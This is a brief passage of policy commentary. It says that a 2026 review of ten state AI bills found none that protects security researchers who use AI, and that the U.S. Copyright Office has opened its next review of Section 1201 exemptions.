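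New state laws may not help researchers much. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of the ten bills it examined protects researchers who use AI in security work. Federal rules could still change, since the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened its next review of Section 1201 exemptions in June and issued a notice of proposed rules in October.
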